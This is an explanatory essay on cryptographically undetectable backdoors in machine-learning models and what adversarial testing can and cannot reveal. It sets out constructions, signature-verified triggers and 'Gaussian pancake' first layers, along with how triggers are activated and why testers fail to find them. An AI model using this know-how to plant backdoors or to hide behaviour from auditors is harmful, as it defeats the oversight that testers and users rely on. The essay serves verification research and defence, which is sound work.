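# Undetectable backdoors and the limits of adversarial testing of AI models

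## What testing a model by questions can and cannot show

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that makes the model behave differently on inputs that meet a secret condition. On all other inputs the model works normally, so ordinary users have no reason to suspect anything. Researchers have been planting backdoors in experimental models, and building tools to find them, since at least 2017, mostly by trial and error. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no tester with realistic computing power will find by sending the model inputs and looking at the outputs. The proof depends on an assumption that most of modern cryptography also depends on.

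The result bears directly on adversarial testing (also called red-teaming), in which people search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Suppose two states distrust each other, and one of them, the host state, lets experts from the other query its advanced model. The experts are eager to find a fault, but after weeks of work and ten million queries they have found nothing. Their government now has to decide what to conclude from that. The host state does too, because its own officials may not know everything that a contractor or an insider put into the model.

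The case is hypothetical, but governments are moving towards it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech of 10 November in which the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing methods is much less than sharing access to the models. Some proposals go further: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes international inspectors who watch evaluations alongside the developer's own researchers. The inspectors would need enough access to be sure they were looking at the right model, and that access is itself a security risk. Testers who can reach a model only through a public website or programming interface learn less, because they see how it behaves but not how it was trained.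 *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a model that is open to misuse, where testers may not be able to tell whether someone removed its safeguards or the safeguards were poor to begin with.

### Access, effort and indistinguishability

A trigger is an input, or a feature of an input, that switches on the hidden behaviour. It can be one odd word in a prompt or something more diffuse, such as a style of writing. In the cryptographic designs, the attacker also holds a backdoor key, a secret used to turn an ordinary input into a triggering one.

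A tester with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Anyone who uses a chatbot through its website has this access, as do the rival testers. A tester with white-box access also has the full description of the model, including its weights, which are the numbers set by training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that hiding a backdoor from a white-box tester is strictly harder, because such a tester can run every black-box check and also inspect the model's internals. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much more limited kind of access, in which the tester sees only summary statistics, such as the average error on a data set. A state that published benchmark scores but withheld the model would be giving testers roughly this kind of access.

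Cryptographers measure effort against a security parameter n, which one can think of as the length of the secret in bits. A tester is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with n, like n² or n³ but not 2ⁿ. For n = 256, n³ is about 17 million steps, which a phone can run easily, while 2ⁿ has 78 digits. The tester may use randomness and may base each query on the answers so far.

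A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. The chance of guessing an n-bit key in one attempt, 2⁻ⁿ, is negligible. A tester with a 1/n² chance per attempt can make n² attempts, still be efficient, and expect to succeed about once, so that chance is not negligible. When the chance per attempt is negligible, an efficient tester's overall chance stays negligible even after repeated attempts. For example, a billion billion guesses at a 256-bit key succeed with a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁹.

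Two sources of samples are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient tester can tell them apart. Give any efficient algorithm A a sample Z from one source or the other, and let it answer 1 or 0. The requirement is that

|Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from the first source] − Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from the second]|

is negligible. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* uses a loaded die to show what fails this requirement. If the die lands on six one time in five, a couple of thousand rolls will give it away. Compare that with a million truly random bits, set against a million bits that a good cipher has stretched out of a 256-bit key. The cipher can produce only a vanishing fraction of all the million-bit strings, so as distributions the two could hardly be further apart. Nobody knows an efficient test that separates them.

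The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares two sources of models. The first is the honest training procedure, which produces clean models according to a probability distribution, called the reference distribution. The second is the attacker's procedure. A backdoor is undetectable, at a stated level of access, if no efficient tester can tell which source a model came from. A clean model may still have many faults, because the standard for comparison is honest training, not perfection.

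### The ordinary statistical limit

Even without an attacker, the number of queries limits what a test with no failures can show. Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of the queries in some distribution, and testers draw N queries independently from that distribution. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e⁻ᵖᴺ. This chance falls to 5% when pN equals ln 20, or about 3. If the failure rate were above 3/N, the test would find at least one failure at least 95% of the time, so 3/N is the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate.

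Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes using it when a drug trial finds no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule with a warning that applies equally to models: zero observed events do not show that a drug is harmless, and readers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked.

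For the rival testers, ten million clean queries give an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the failure rate. If the model then answers a billion queries a day from the same distribution, that bound allows 300 expected failures a day. To lower it to one expected failure a day, the testers would need three billion clean queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in deployment. A thousand clean queries are compatible with three million failures in a billion.

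O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states that the rule also requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure. Testers who search hard for faults break both conditions, because they follow hunches and base each query on the last answer. This usually makes them better at finding faults than random sampling would be, but it yields no 3/N figure. That figure applies only to the part of their work that was random sampling, and only to the distribution they sampled, so ten million questions in English put no bound on failures in Korean.

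The bound also depends on what testers believed beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that prior information is especially valuable when the count of events is zero. Suppose the host state's engineers have logs of 90 million earlier queries from the same distribution without a failure. With the new ten million, their bound falls to 3 in 100 million, or 30 failures a day. Rival testers who don't trust the logs still have a bound of 300 failures a day.

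Testers can learn more from a clean sample than that it contains no failures. Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that draws a refusal 999 times in 1,000 will probably look clean on a single try, yet its elicitation probability is 0.001. The researchers fit a curve to the ten highest values in the evaluation set and extrapolate to the rarer and worse queries that a larger volume would bring. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. It also needs queries that almost work, because it extrapolates from them, and a well-made secret trigger may not leave any.

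### Inputs chosen by someone who holds a secret

The failure rates discussed so far assume that nobody chooses inputs to make the model fail. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which someone does. A bank pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans based on the customer's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. Before using the classifier, the bank tests it on held-out past applications and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised. However, Snoogle has built in a backdoor. It then sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them how to change a few insignificant digits of the loan amount so that the classifier approves the loan.

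The attacker needs two efficient algorithms. The first, Backdoor, replaces honest training and returns a classifier h and a backdoor key. The second, Activate, takes an input x and the key and returns an altered input x′ within a small fixed distance of x, such that h(x′) is the opposite of h(x). In the strongest constructions this works for every x, so the attacker can sell altered inputs to any customer.

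The bank's accuracy test was bound to find nothing wrong. If triggering inputs turned up among ordinary applications at any noticeable rate, testing could distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honest one. So, as Goldwasser and colleagues observe, an undetectable backdoor's triggers must be vanishingly rare in the data. If a random application meets Snoogle's secret condition with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a bank receiving a billion applications a day would wait about 3 × 10¹⁸ years for one to arrive by accident. The 3/N bound holds, because the trigger rate is far below it, but it covers only applications drawn at random. It doesn't protect the bank from Snoogle's customers, who submit applications that meet the condition on the first attempt.

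The bank can also choose its test inputs instead of sampling them. The rarity of inputs that trigger the backdoor is then no longer the obstacle, but the computation needed to find one is. With an ordinary flaw, a searcher can often find inputs that partly work and adjust them until they work fully. Goldwasser and colleagues prevent this by tying the secret condition to a digital signature, which nobody can feasibly forge without the key. They prove that without the key it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), lecture notes from a course at MIT, explains that a tester who could tell the two apart by querying them would have broken the signature scheme.

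The rival testers are in the same position as the bank. Their ten million queries can put an upper limit on the rate of failures in everyday use, and their deliberate search for faults can uncover those that a determined outsider would also find. Neither method can reveal a behaviour that only someone with the key can trigger, whether that is the host state or someone unknown to it.

### Four different tasks

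"Finding a backdoor" can mean several things, and a proof about one of them may tell you nothing about the rest. For the bank, the tasks are:

- Detecting that a backdoor exists: deciding whether the classifier came from honest training or from Snoogle's other procedure. The answer is a yes or a no.
- Producing a trigger: coming up with one application that switches the hidden behaviour on.
- Reconstructing the trigger rule: writing a procedure that sorts applications into triggering and ordinary ones, including applications that nobody has seen yet.
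- Removing the behaviour: making sure that triggers no longer work, whether or not there were any.

People confuse failing to find a trigger with showing that a model has no backdoor, partly because the standard detection tools work by searching for triggers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes how these tools typically reverse-engineer a candidate trigger and check whether it is suspiciously effective. Neural Cleanse, a well-known example, looks for the smallest change that pushes inputs into a given class, and flags the model if one class needs an abnormally small change. It works well on triggers that form a compact patch in an image but can miss triggers spread across the whole picture. An incautious user who sees no trigger reported then concludes that the model has no backdoor. A user can also make the opposite mistake of treating one bad answer as proof that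 someone planted a backdoor, when honestly trained classifiers make strange errors too.

An expert who can read the weights may detect a signature-based backdoor by spotting the part of the model that checks signatures. The expert can then recover the backdoor's rule, since checking a signature takes only public information, but still cannot produce a trigger, because making a signature takes the secret key.

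A tester may also have a trigger without knowing the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. This hardly matters when the trigger is one fixed word, because blocking that word ends the problem. But Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a richer rule allows unlimited triggers, so an attacker can make a new one whenever the defender blocks one.

A backdoor can be removed without being detected. If the bank rounded every loan amount to the nearest thousand before passing it to the classifier, it would erase the digits that Snoogle's customers alter, without ever learning whether Snoogle had cheated. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 proofs, compared this sort of cleaning to hand sanitizer, which people can use without knowing whether their hands are dirty. The bank does have to guess correctly where a trigger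 would be.

Kaneko proves that if an attacker installs a backdoor purely through the labels of corrupted training examples, a defender with white-box access can reconstruct the trigger rule from as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including both triggering and ordinary ones. He claims this only for the task of reconstruction. Testers who have never seen a trigger lack the triggering examples, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not by itself provide them.

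## Hiding a trigger behind a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues formally define what Snoogle's scheme must achieve, and then achieve it with a digital signature. A phone uses digital signatures to check that a software update came from the manufacturer.

### The formal definition

The definition starts from an honest, efficient training algorithm, Train, which draws labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h. The classifier maps every input to 1 or −1 (for the bank, approve or reject). Train makes random choices, so h can differ from run to run, and the probability distribution of h is the reference distribution.

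In symbols, Train and the attacker's two algorithms, Backdoor and Activate, are:

Trainᴰ(1ⁿ) → h

Backdoorᴰ(1ⁿ) → (h̃, bk)

Activate(x; bk) → x′

Here h̃ is the backdoored classifier and bk is the backdoor key. The expression 1ⁿ, a string of n ones, is the cryptographers' way of giving an algorithm the security parameter. For every input x on which the backdoor works, the attacker needs

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

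γ is the largest change allowed. For models that return a score between −1 and 1 instead of a verdict, Activate also takes a target of 1 or −1, and the score on x′ must be within a small margin β of that target.

The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if Train and Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable sources of classifiers, whatever the data distribution D. For a tester A with black-box access, this means that

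|Pr[A answers 1 after querying h] − Pr[A answers 1 after querying h̃]|

is negligible in n.

Undetectability "with respect to Train" means that h̃ is compared with the honest classifiers Train produces. The bank can find out what those look like if it prescribed the training procedure. But if Snoogle chose the procedure and kept it private, the bank has nothing to compare h̃ with and is in a worse position than the definition assumes.

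The definition allows the attacker to tamper with the training data, the random numbers or the finished classifier. The signature construction alters only the finished classifier, so the attacker doesn't need the training data.

### A checksum that almost no input meets

Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler backdoor that uses no cryptography. It starts with a trained network N with d numerical inputs and a number n much smaller than d (they suggest 2,048). The attacker divides the d inputs into n groups and draws a secret string v of n random bits.

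A group's parity bit is 1 if an odd number of its values are zero or above, and 0 if an even number are. The input meets the checksum if all n parity bits match the n bits of v.

For any given input, each parity agrees with its random bit with probability 1/2, so all n agree with probability 2⁻ⁿ. But changing the sign of one value in a group reverses that group's parity. Someone who knows v can therefore make any input meet the checksum by changing at most one value per group, or n values in total.

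Suppose there are twelve inputs in three groups of four, and v is 101. An application arrives with three, one and two non-negative values in its groups, so the parities are 1, 1 and 0. The attacker flips one sign in the second group and one in the third, which changes the parities to 1, 0 and 1, matching v. With three groups, one random input in eight would satisfy the checksum by chance. With 2,048 groups, the probability is 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸.

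The attacker now builds a larger network, N′, that runs N and the checksum side by side. A few neurons can compute AND, OR and NOT, so a neural network can carry out any such check. N′ returns N's answer unless the input satisfies the checksum, in which case it returns the sign of one designated input value. To use the backdoor, the attacker sets that value's sign to the desired answer, then flips the signs of other values so that the parities satisfy the checksum. This takes at most n + 1 changes in total. Because only signs change, no value becomes unusually large.

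This simple design is enough to hide the backdoor from testers who can only send queries, without assuming that any computational problem is hard. Until a query meets the checksum, N′ answers exactly as N would, so the answers don't depend on v. A tester who sends q queries therefore has at most a q/2ⁿ chance of meeting the checksum, even with unlimited computing power.

The design fails against anyone who reads the network, because the groups and the string v are both written into it. A reader can copy them and repair parities just as the attacker does. Triggers also reveal the secret. Someone who knows the groups can find v from a single triggering input, since its parities are v. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that someone with enough triggers can recover the secret without looking inside the network.

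### Replacing the checksum with a signature

The checksum's weakness is that the network needs the secret v to check an input, and v is also all that anyone needs to make an input pass. A digital signature scheme removes this weakness by using two keys. It consists of three efficient algorithms:

- Gen(1ⁿ) produces a signing key sk, which its owner keeps secret, and a verification key vk, which anyone may see.
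- Sign(sk, m) produces a signature σ on a message m.
- Verify(vk, m, σ) accepts or rejects the signature.

Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme through a game. A forger receives vk and can request signatures on messages of its choice, picking each one after seeing the earlier signatures. It wins if it produces a valid message-signature pair that it was not given. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger has a negligible chance of winning. "Strongly" means that a new signature on a message that was already signed also counts as a win.

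To build the backdoor, treat each input as a string of d bits and split it into three parts (w, y, σ). The last part, σ, has the length of a signature, which is n bits. The part y is a single bit, and w is everything else. The backdoored model then works as follows:

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

On almost every input, the bits in σ are not a valid signature on the rest, so h̃ returns the same output as h. The backdoor key is the signing key sk. To activate the backdoor, the key holder leaves w unchanged, sets y to 0 for approval or 1 for rejection, signs (w, y), and writes the signature into the last n bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits, so the altered input is within Euclidean distance √(n + 1) of the original.

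The signature covers w and y together, so each trigger works for only one application. If a customer passes the signature on to a neighbour, Verify will reject it because the neighbour's w is different. Verify will also reject the signature if a rival changes y to try to turn the customer's approval into a rejection.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, tested this idea on image classifiers by hiding signatures in the pixels. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the clean model's accuracy was 80.11%. The backdoored model had the same accuracy when a signature was present but in the wrong place, and 1.03% when the signature was valid and in the right place. A signature misplaced by a single pixel left the backdoor inactive, so a tester who adjusts inputs step by step gets no sign of getting closer to the trigger. The verifier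 was a separate block connected to the network, so the results show how such a backdoor behaves, but not that it could be hidden from someone inspecting the model.

### Turning a successful tester into a forger

Goldwasser and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.4) that if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist, an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor for every training procedure. The proof is a reduction, meaning it converts any method of defeating the backdoor into a method of forging signatures.

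Suppose an efficient tester, given the full description of h̃, could with non-negligible probability find an input on which h̃ and h give different answers. A forger who has a verification key vk but no signing key could then use this tester. The forger runs Train to get an honest classifier h, attaches the verification step with vk to make h̃, and gives h̃ to the tester. When the tester returns an input (w, y, σ) on which the two classifiers differ, the forger submits σ as a signature on (w, y).

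The signature must be valid, because h̃ can differ from h only when Verify accepts. So the forger succeeds exactly as often as the tester does. Besides running the tester, the forger only has to train one classifier and attach the verifier, which is efficient because Train is. An efficient tester of this kind would give an efficient forger, which the signature scheme's security rules out.

So querying h̃ can't reveal the backdoor either. As long as no query carries a valid signature, h̃ gives a tester the same answers as h. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because those answers are also the same. The probability of any given verdict differs between h and h̃ by at most the probability that one of the tester's queries contains a forged signature.

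The tester in this argument could read all the weights of h̃, including vk, and still not find a trigger. This makes the backdoor unelicitable, meaning that no efficient tester can produce a triggering input, even one who can see that something is odd in the weights. The oddity is easy to see in this construction because the verification logic stays explicit in the weights, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out.

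Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a less conspicuous verifier. It uses a signature scheme based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and fits into a network only four layers deep. It looks more like a naturally trained network, but they could not prove that an inspector would miss it. Their proof of white-box undetectability uses a different construction.

The reduction implies that any fault the rival testers find by querying the backdoored model is also present in the honest model. The testers could report many real faults, and the host state's engineers could fix them all, without anyone getting closer to finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that further training also usually leaves this kind of backdoor in place.

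The same reasoning limits what a certificate of robustness can mean. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. If a training procedure produces a classifier guaranteed to have no adversarial examples, an attacker can add the signature check to it, and every input will then have an adversarial example close by. An efficient auditor using only queries can't tell the two classifiers apart, so any efficient query-based procedure that certifies the robust one will almost always certify the backdoored one too.

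### Triggers that nobody can copy

Snoogle sells its triggers, so outsiders will get hold of some of them. If the backdoor used the checksum, an investigator who collected ten thousand altered applications could work out how to make more. Signatures make this infeasible, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

The definition of non-replicability compares a buyer and an outsider. Both have the full description of h̃, but only the buyer can obtain triggers for inputs of its choice. Each tries to produce a new pair of inputs within distance γ of each other for which h̃ gives different answers. Reusing a trigger the buyer obtained does not count. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient buyer, there is an efficient outsider whose chance of success is at most negligibly lower.

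The definition is comparative because an honest classifier may have adversarial examples of its own, which anyone might find. In their lecture notes, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use a simpler version, which requires that nobody without the key can feasibly find such a pair. A classifier with ordinary adversarial examples would often fail that requirement whether or not it had a backdoor. The simpler version also doesn't cover an investigator who has triggers to study.

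The proof uses the forger's game again. Each purchased trigger is a message with a valid signature, which is what a forger may request. Under strong unforgeability, even ten thousand of these pairs don't help the buyer produce another valid one. Ordinary unforgeability wouldn't be enough, because the buyer might find a second valid signature for a message it had already bought, which would give it a new trigger.

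Any new pair the buyer finds must therefore come from an ordinary flaw in h. The proof must also show that the triggers didn't help the buyer find that flaw. Goldwasser and colleagues do this by constructing an outsider who generates new signing and verification keys, replaces the verification key in h̃ with the new one, and runs the buyer's algorithm on the modified model. Whenever the algorithm requests a trigger, the outsider makes one with the new signing key. Any flaw the algorithm finds in h also exists in the original model, because changing the keys doesn't change h, so the outsider does as well as the buyer without seeing a genuine trigger.

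### How small the chances are

The theorem describes what happens as n grows and gives no figures for any particular model. In the following illustrative calculation, someone tries to match a 128-bit target string exactly by guessing blindly.

| Guesser | Number of guesses | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten million queries by the rival testers | about 2²³ | about 2⁻¹⁰⁵ (3 in 10³²) |
| A billion guesses a second for a year | about 2⁵⁵ | about 2⁻⁷³ (1 in 10²²) |
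| 10²¹ guesses a second for a year | about 2⁹⁵ | about 2⁻³³ (1 in 10 billion) |

Making 10²¹ guesses a second would take a thousand supercomputers of the fastest class, which perform 10¹⁸ operations a second, even if each machine could test a guess in a single operation. No host would answer queries at anything like that rate, so the last row could apply only to a tester who has the weights and can run the verifier on private hardware. An attacker who is still worried can choose a 256-bit target, which lowers the chance in that row to about 2⁻¹⁶¹.

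Forgers can do better than blind guessing by exploiting weaknesses in the mathematics of the scheme, so a 512-bit signature offers less than 512 bits of security. Cryptographers rate a scheme by the best known attack, so 128-bit security means that this attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. A better attack would lower the rating. If training the model takes 10²⁶ operations, or about 2⁸⁶, the work that the reduction adds for the forger is still a tiny fraction of 2¹²⁸.

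### What the proof assumes

The main assumption is that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can reverse it on a random input except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a standard candidate, since recovering the primes from their product seems very hard for ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that any one-way function exists, and such a proof would also prove that P does not equal NP.

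Cryptographers have known since 1990 that any one-way function is enough to build a strongly unforgeable signature scheme. The assumption that one-way functions exist is among the weakest in cryptography, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls it minimal. If it were false, secure signatures would be impossible, as would most of the encryption that protects banking and government communications. The checksum would still defeat testers who can only query the model, so an attacker needs the assumption only for protection against people who read the weights or collect triggers.

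The signing key must also stay secret, because anyone who steals it or buys it from an insider can activate the backdoor as easily as its maker can. A defector with the key would help the rival testers more than any number of queries, since they could use the key to prepare one trigger and demonstrate the backdoor immediately.

The input must also have room for a signature. The theorem requires inputs longer than n + 1 bits. Ngo and colleagues used the common Ed25519 scheme, whose signatures are 64 bytes, or 512 bits. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, has 3,072 colour values, so hiding one bit in each gives plenty of space. Signatures from another scheme, Dilithium2, take 2,420 bytes, or about 19,000 bits. They were too long for the CIFAR-10 images but fit into the larger ones from ImageNet.

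The loan example is a simplification. At about 3.3 bits per decimal digit, an Ed25519 signature would take up 155 digits, far more than any loan amount has. Snoogle would need an application with long free-text fields or a scanned document attached. The bank would also have to pass this material to the classifier unchanged, because overwriting the part that holds the signature would disable the trigger.

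Finally, the black-box proof assumes that the tester sees only the model's answers. Ngo and colleagues found that extracting and checking a Dilithium2 signature took up to 25.8 times as long as the smallest classifier they tested took to process an image. The relative overhead was smaller for larger networks. A tester who can time the answers, and who knows how long an honest model should take, has information that the proof does not cover, so a careful attacker would also have to hide the delay.

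### What a quantum computer would change

The theorem allows any strongly unforgeable signature scheme, but a large quantum computer could break some widely used ones. Much of the world follows standards set by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, its 2023 standard covers RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519. A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could compute the signing key for any of these from the verification key.

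No existing machine can do this, but estimates of the resources needed are falling. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) describes a public contest to design a circuit that uses fewer resources for one central step of an attack on the signatures that protect cryptocurrencies. In about two months, contestants cut their resource score by 86%, with a design that uses 1,151 logical qubits. A logical qubit is an idealised, error-free unit that engineers would have to build from many physical qubits. The researchers stressed that their circuit leaves out error correction and is not a full implementation of Shor's algorithm.

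The effect on a signature-based backdoor would depend on the tester's access. A tester with the weights could read vk, compute sk and make triggers at will, so the backdoor would no longer be unelicitable or non-replicable. If an attacker used Ed25519 in an open-weight model today, anyone who kept a copy could activate the backdoor once a suitable machine existed, even years later, and the attacker could not update the copies already downloaded.

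A quantum computer would help a tester with black-box access much less. Shor's algorithm needs the verification key as input, and the model's ordinary answers don't contain it, so the tester would still have to guess.

An attacker who wants the backdoor to last can choose a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. NIST approved two standards for such schemes in August 2024. ML-DSA derives from the Dilithium family that Ngo and colleagues tested, and its security depends on the difficulty of lattice problems. NIST describes it as "believed to be secure" even against an adversary with a large quantum computer, but this is weaker than a proof. SLH-DSA, set out by Cooper (2024) in *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard*, relies on hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse, rather than on lattices. NIST has also been preparing a third standard,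 FN-DSA, which is also lattice-based and had not appeared by June 2026, according to IETF's *AUTH48*, an editorial exchange about a guide to these schemes for engineers.

The newer schemes produce longer signatures, which fit into fewer kinds of input and are harder to conceal. A Dilithium2 signature is about 38 times as long as an Ed25519 signature. Two of NIST's three choices also depend on lattice problems, for which someone may yet find a fast algorithm. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) reports that in May 2026 NIST advanced nine more candidates in case that happens. They come from four branches of mathematics, and only one uses lattices. Since the theorem works with any strongly unforgeable scheme, an attacker could adopt whichever one remains secure, as long as its signatures fit into the model's input.

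## Backdoors that stay hidden when the weights are open

Opening the weights exposes a signature-based backdoor, because anyone inspecting the model can see the signature verifier. If Snoogle had to hand over its loan classifier as a file, others could find the backdoor, but only Snoogle could create inputs that trigger it.

To stay hidden from the bank in that case, the backdoor must be white-box undetectable, even to a tester who also has the training data. The attacker therefore can't attach extra machinery, because every weight must look like one that honest training could have produced. If training involves no randomness, the bank can rerun it on the same data and compare the two classifiers' weights. So the attacker needs a training procedure that uses random numbers, and must replace them with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern.

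Goldwasser and colleagues did this for two simple kinds of network.

### Random Fourier Features

Rahimi and Recht published the first of these training methods, Random Fourier Features, in 2007. The honest algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw m random vectors g₁, …, gₘ, each with d entries, where d is the number of input values. Every entry comes from the standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Also draw m random phases b₁, …, bₘ between 0 and 1.
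2. Convert each input x into m features, φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)). Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product: multiply matching entries and add up the results.
3. Use the training data to choose weights w₁, …, wₘ. The classifier's answer is the sign of w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x).

Each feature is like a hand on a dial. The hand has made ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ turns, and the cosine is its horizontal position. Training sets only the weights in step 3 and leaves the first layer as it was drawn. With enough features, the method still approximates a well-known but much slower one that classifies inputs by their distance from known examples.

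The attacker follows all three steps but draws the vectors gᵢ from a different distribution. The attacker first picks a secret vector, bk, as the backdoor key, then draws each gᵢ from a Gaussian restricted so that ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is extremely close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −0.5. This turns the round Gaussian cloud into a stack of thin parallel layers perpendicular to the key, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

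For a key spread over 100 coordinates, the construction uses a length of 20, so neighbouring layers are only 1/20 apart in a cloud whose standard deviation is 1. Someone looking along the key's direction would see about 80 layers within two standard deviations of the centre. The layers blur into an ordinary bell curve from almost any other direction. Standard detection tools that look for a direction with unusual variance also fail, because slicing the cloud this finely hardly changes its variance. A tester with unlimited computing power could try directions one by one until the layers appeared, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

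### Why adding the key reverses the answer

To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds the key to the input: x′ = x + bk. For a feature with ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ = k + ½, where k is a whole number,

cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + bk⟩ + bᵢ)) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + (2k + 1)π) = −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

The hand makes k full turns and then half a turn more, so it ends up pointing the opposite way. This happens to every feature, whatever the input was. Suppose a classifier has two features, with values 0.8 and −0.5 and weights 0.6 and 0.8. The sum is 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08, so the bank approves the loan. When the applicant adds the key, both features change sign, so the sum becomes −0.08 and the bank rejects the loan.

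The attacker doesn't need to know the weights from step 3, since reversing every feature reverses any weighted sum of them. The backdoor therefore works even if the bank chooses the weights with a method designed to resist adversarial examples.

In practice the inner products are only close to half-integers, so each reversed feature is slightly off. These errors could matter when the original sum is almost zero. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the sum stays at least a small distance from zero on every valid input, and they place the inner products close enough to half-integers that the total error is smaller than that distance. If some inputs break the assumption, the proof still covers the rest.

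In a variant by Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, the inner products are close to whole numbers instead, so every hand makes only full turns and the features stay the same. The key holder can then produce two very different inputs that the classifier treats as identical, but can't use the key to reverse a decision.

### What the theorem promises

Goldwasser and colleagues prove (Theorem 6.3) that this backdoor is white-box undetectable for any data distribution, given the assumption about sums and a hardness assumption about lattices. The proof is again a reduction. Suppose a tester could tell backdoored classifiers from honest ones. Someone with a set of vectors, unsure whether they were ordinary Gaussians or pancakes, could use them as a first layer, train the weights on the data, and give the resulting classifier to the tester. The tester's verdict would reveal which kind they were.

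That would also solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a Gaussian vector and z is a number between 0 and 1, and must decide whether z is purely random or depends on y. In the second case, z is the fractional part of the sum of γ⟨y, s⟩ and a little noise, where s is a secret direction and γ is a large scaling factor. Keeping only the vectors y whose z is close to ½ turns the second case into Gaussian pancakes.

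Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solver for this problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for two old lattice problems. One is to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest vector to within a polynomial factor. The other is to find a full set of independent lattice vectors that are close to the shortest possible. A tester who could efficiently recognise typical backdoored classifiers could therefore use a quantum computer to solve both problems, even for the hardest lattices. The backdoor is safe if at least one of them is hard for quantum computers in the worst case, meaning that no efficient quantum algorithm solves it for every lattice. This assumption is stronger than the existence of one-way functions, but it belongs to the same family as the assumptions behind the newer signature standards.

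The theorem also limits the size of the change. For any constant c the attacker chooses, activating the backdoor alters at most d^(1/c) of the d input values, and the total change has length 2d^(1/2c). With a million input values and c = 3, at most 100 values change, and the total change has length 20. A larger c makes the change smaller but also confines the secret to fewer coordinates, which makes the underlying lattice problem easier to solve. The theorem describes growth rates, so an attacker can't use it to work out how few coordinates the secret can safely occupy.

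Snoogle needs to tamper only with the random numbers. The bank could specify the training data and the algorithm, and demand a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran that algorithm on that data. It could also see all the random numbers, because they are the first layer of the network. None of this would help unless the bank also knew where the numbers came from, so certified randomness matters as a defence.

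### The same idea with ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction, for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The honest network again has randomly drawn Gaussian vectors gᵢ and computes the features ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩). It outputs 1 if the average feature exceeds a threshold set from the data, and −1 otherwise.

The attacker draws the vectors from a Gaussian whose variance is 1 in ordinary directions and slightly higher, 1 + θ, along a secret direction ν. This direction is sparse, meaning that only k of its d entries are non-zero. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of ν to the input. The inner products then vary more, the ReLUs set the negative ones to zero, and the average rises past the threshold. With this backdoor, the attacker can turn a rejection into an approval but not the reverse.

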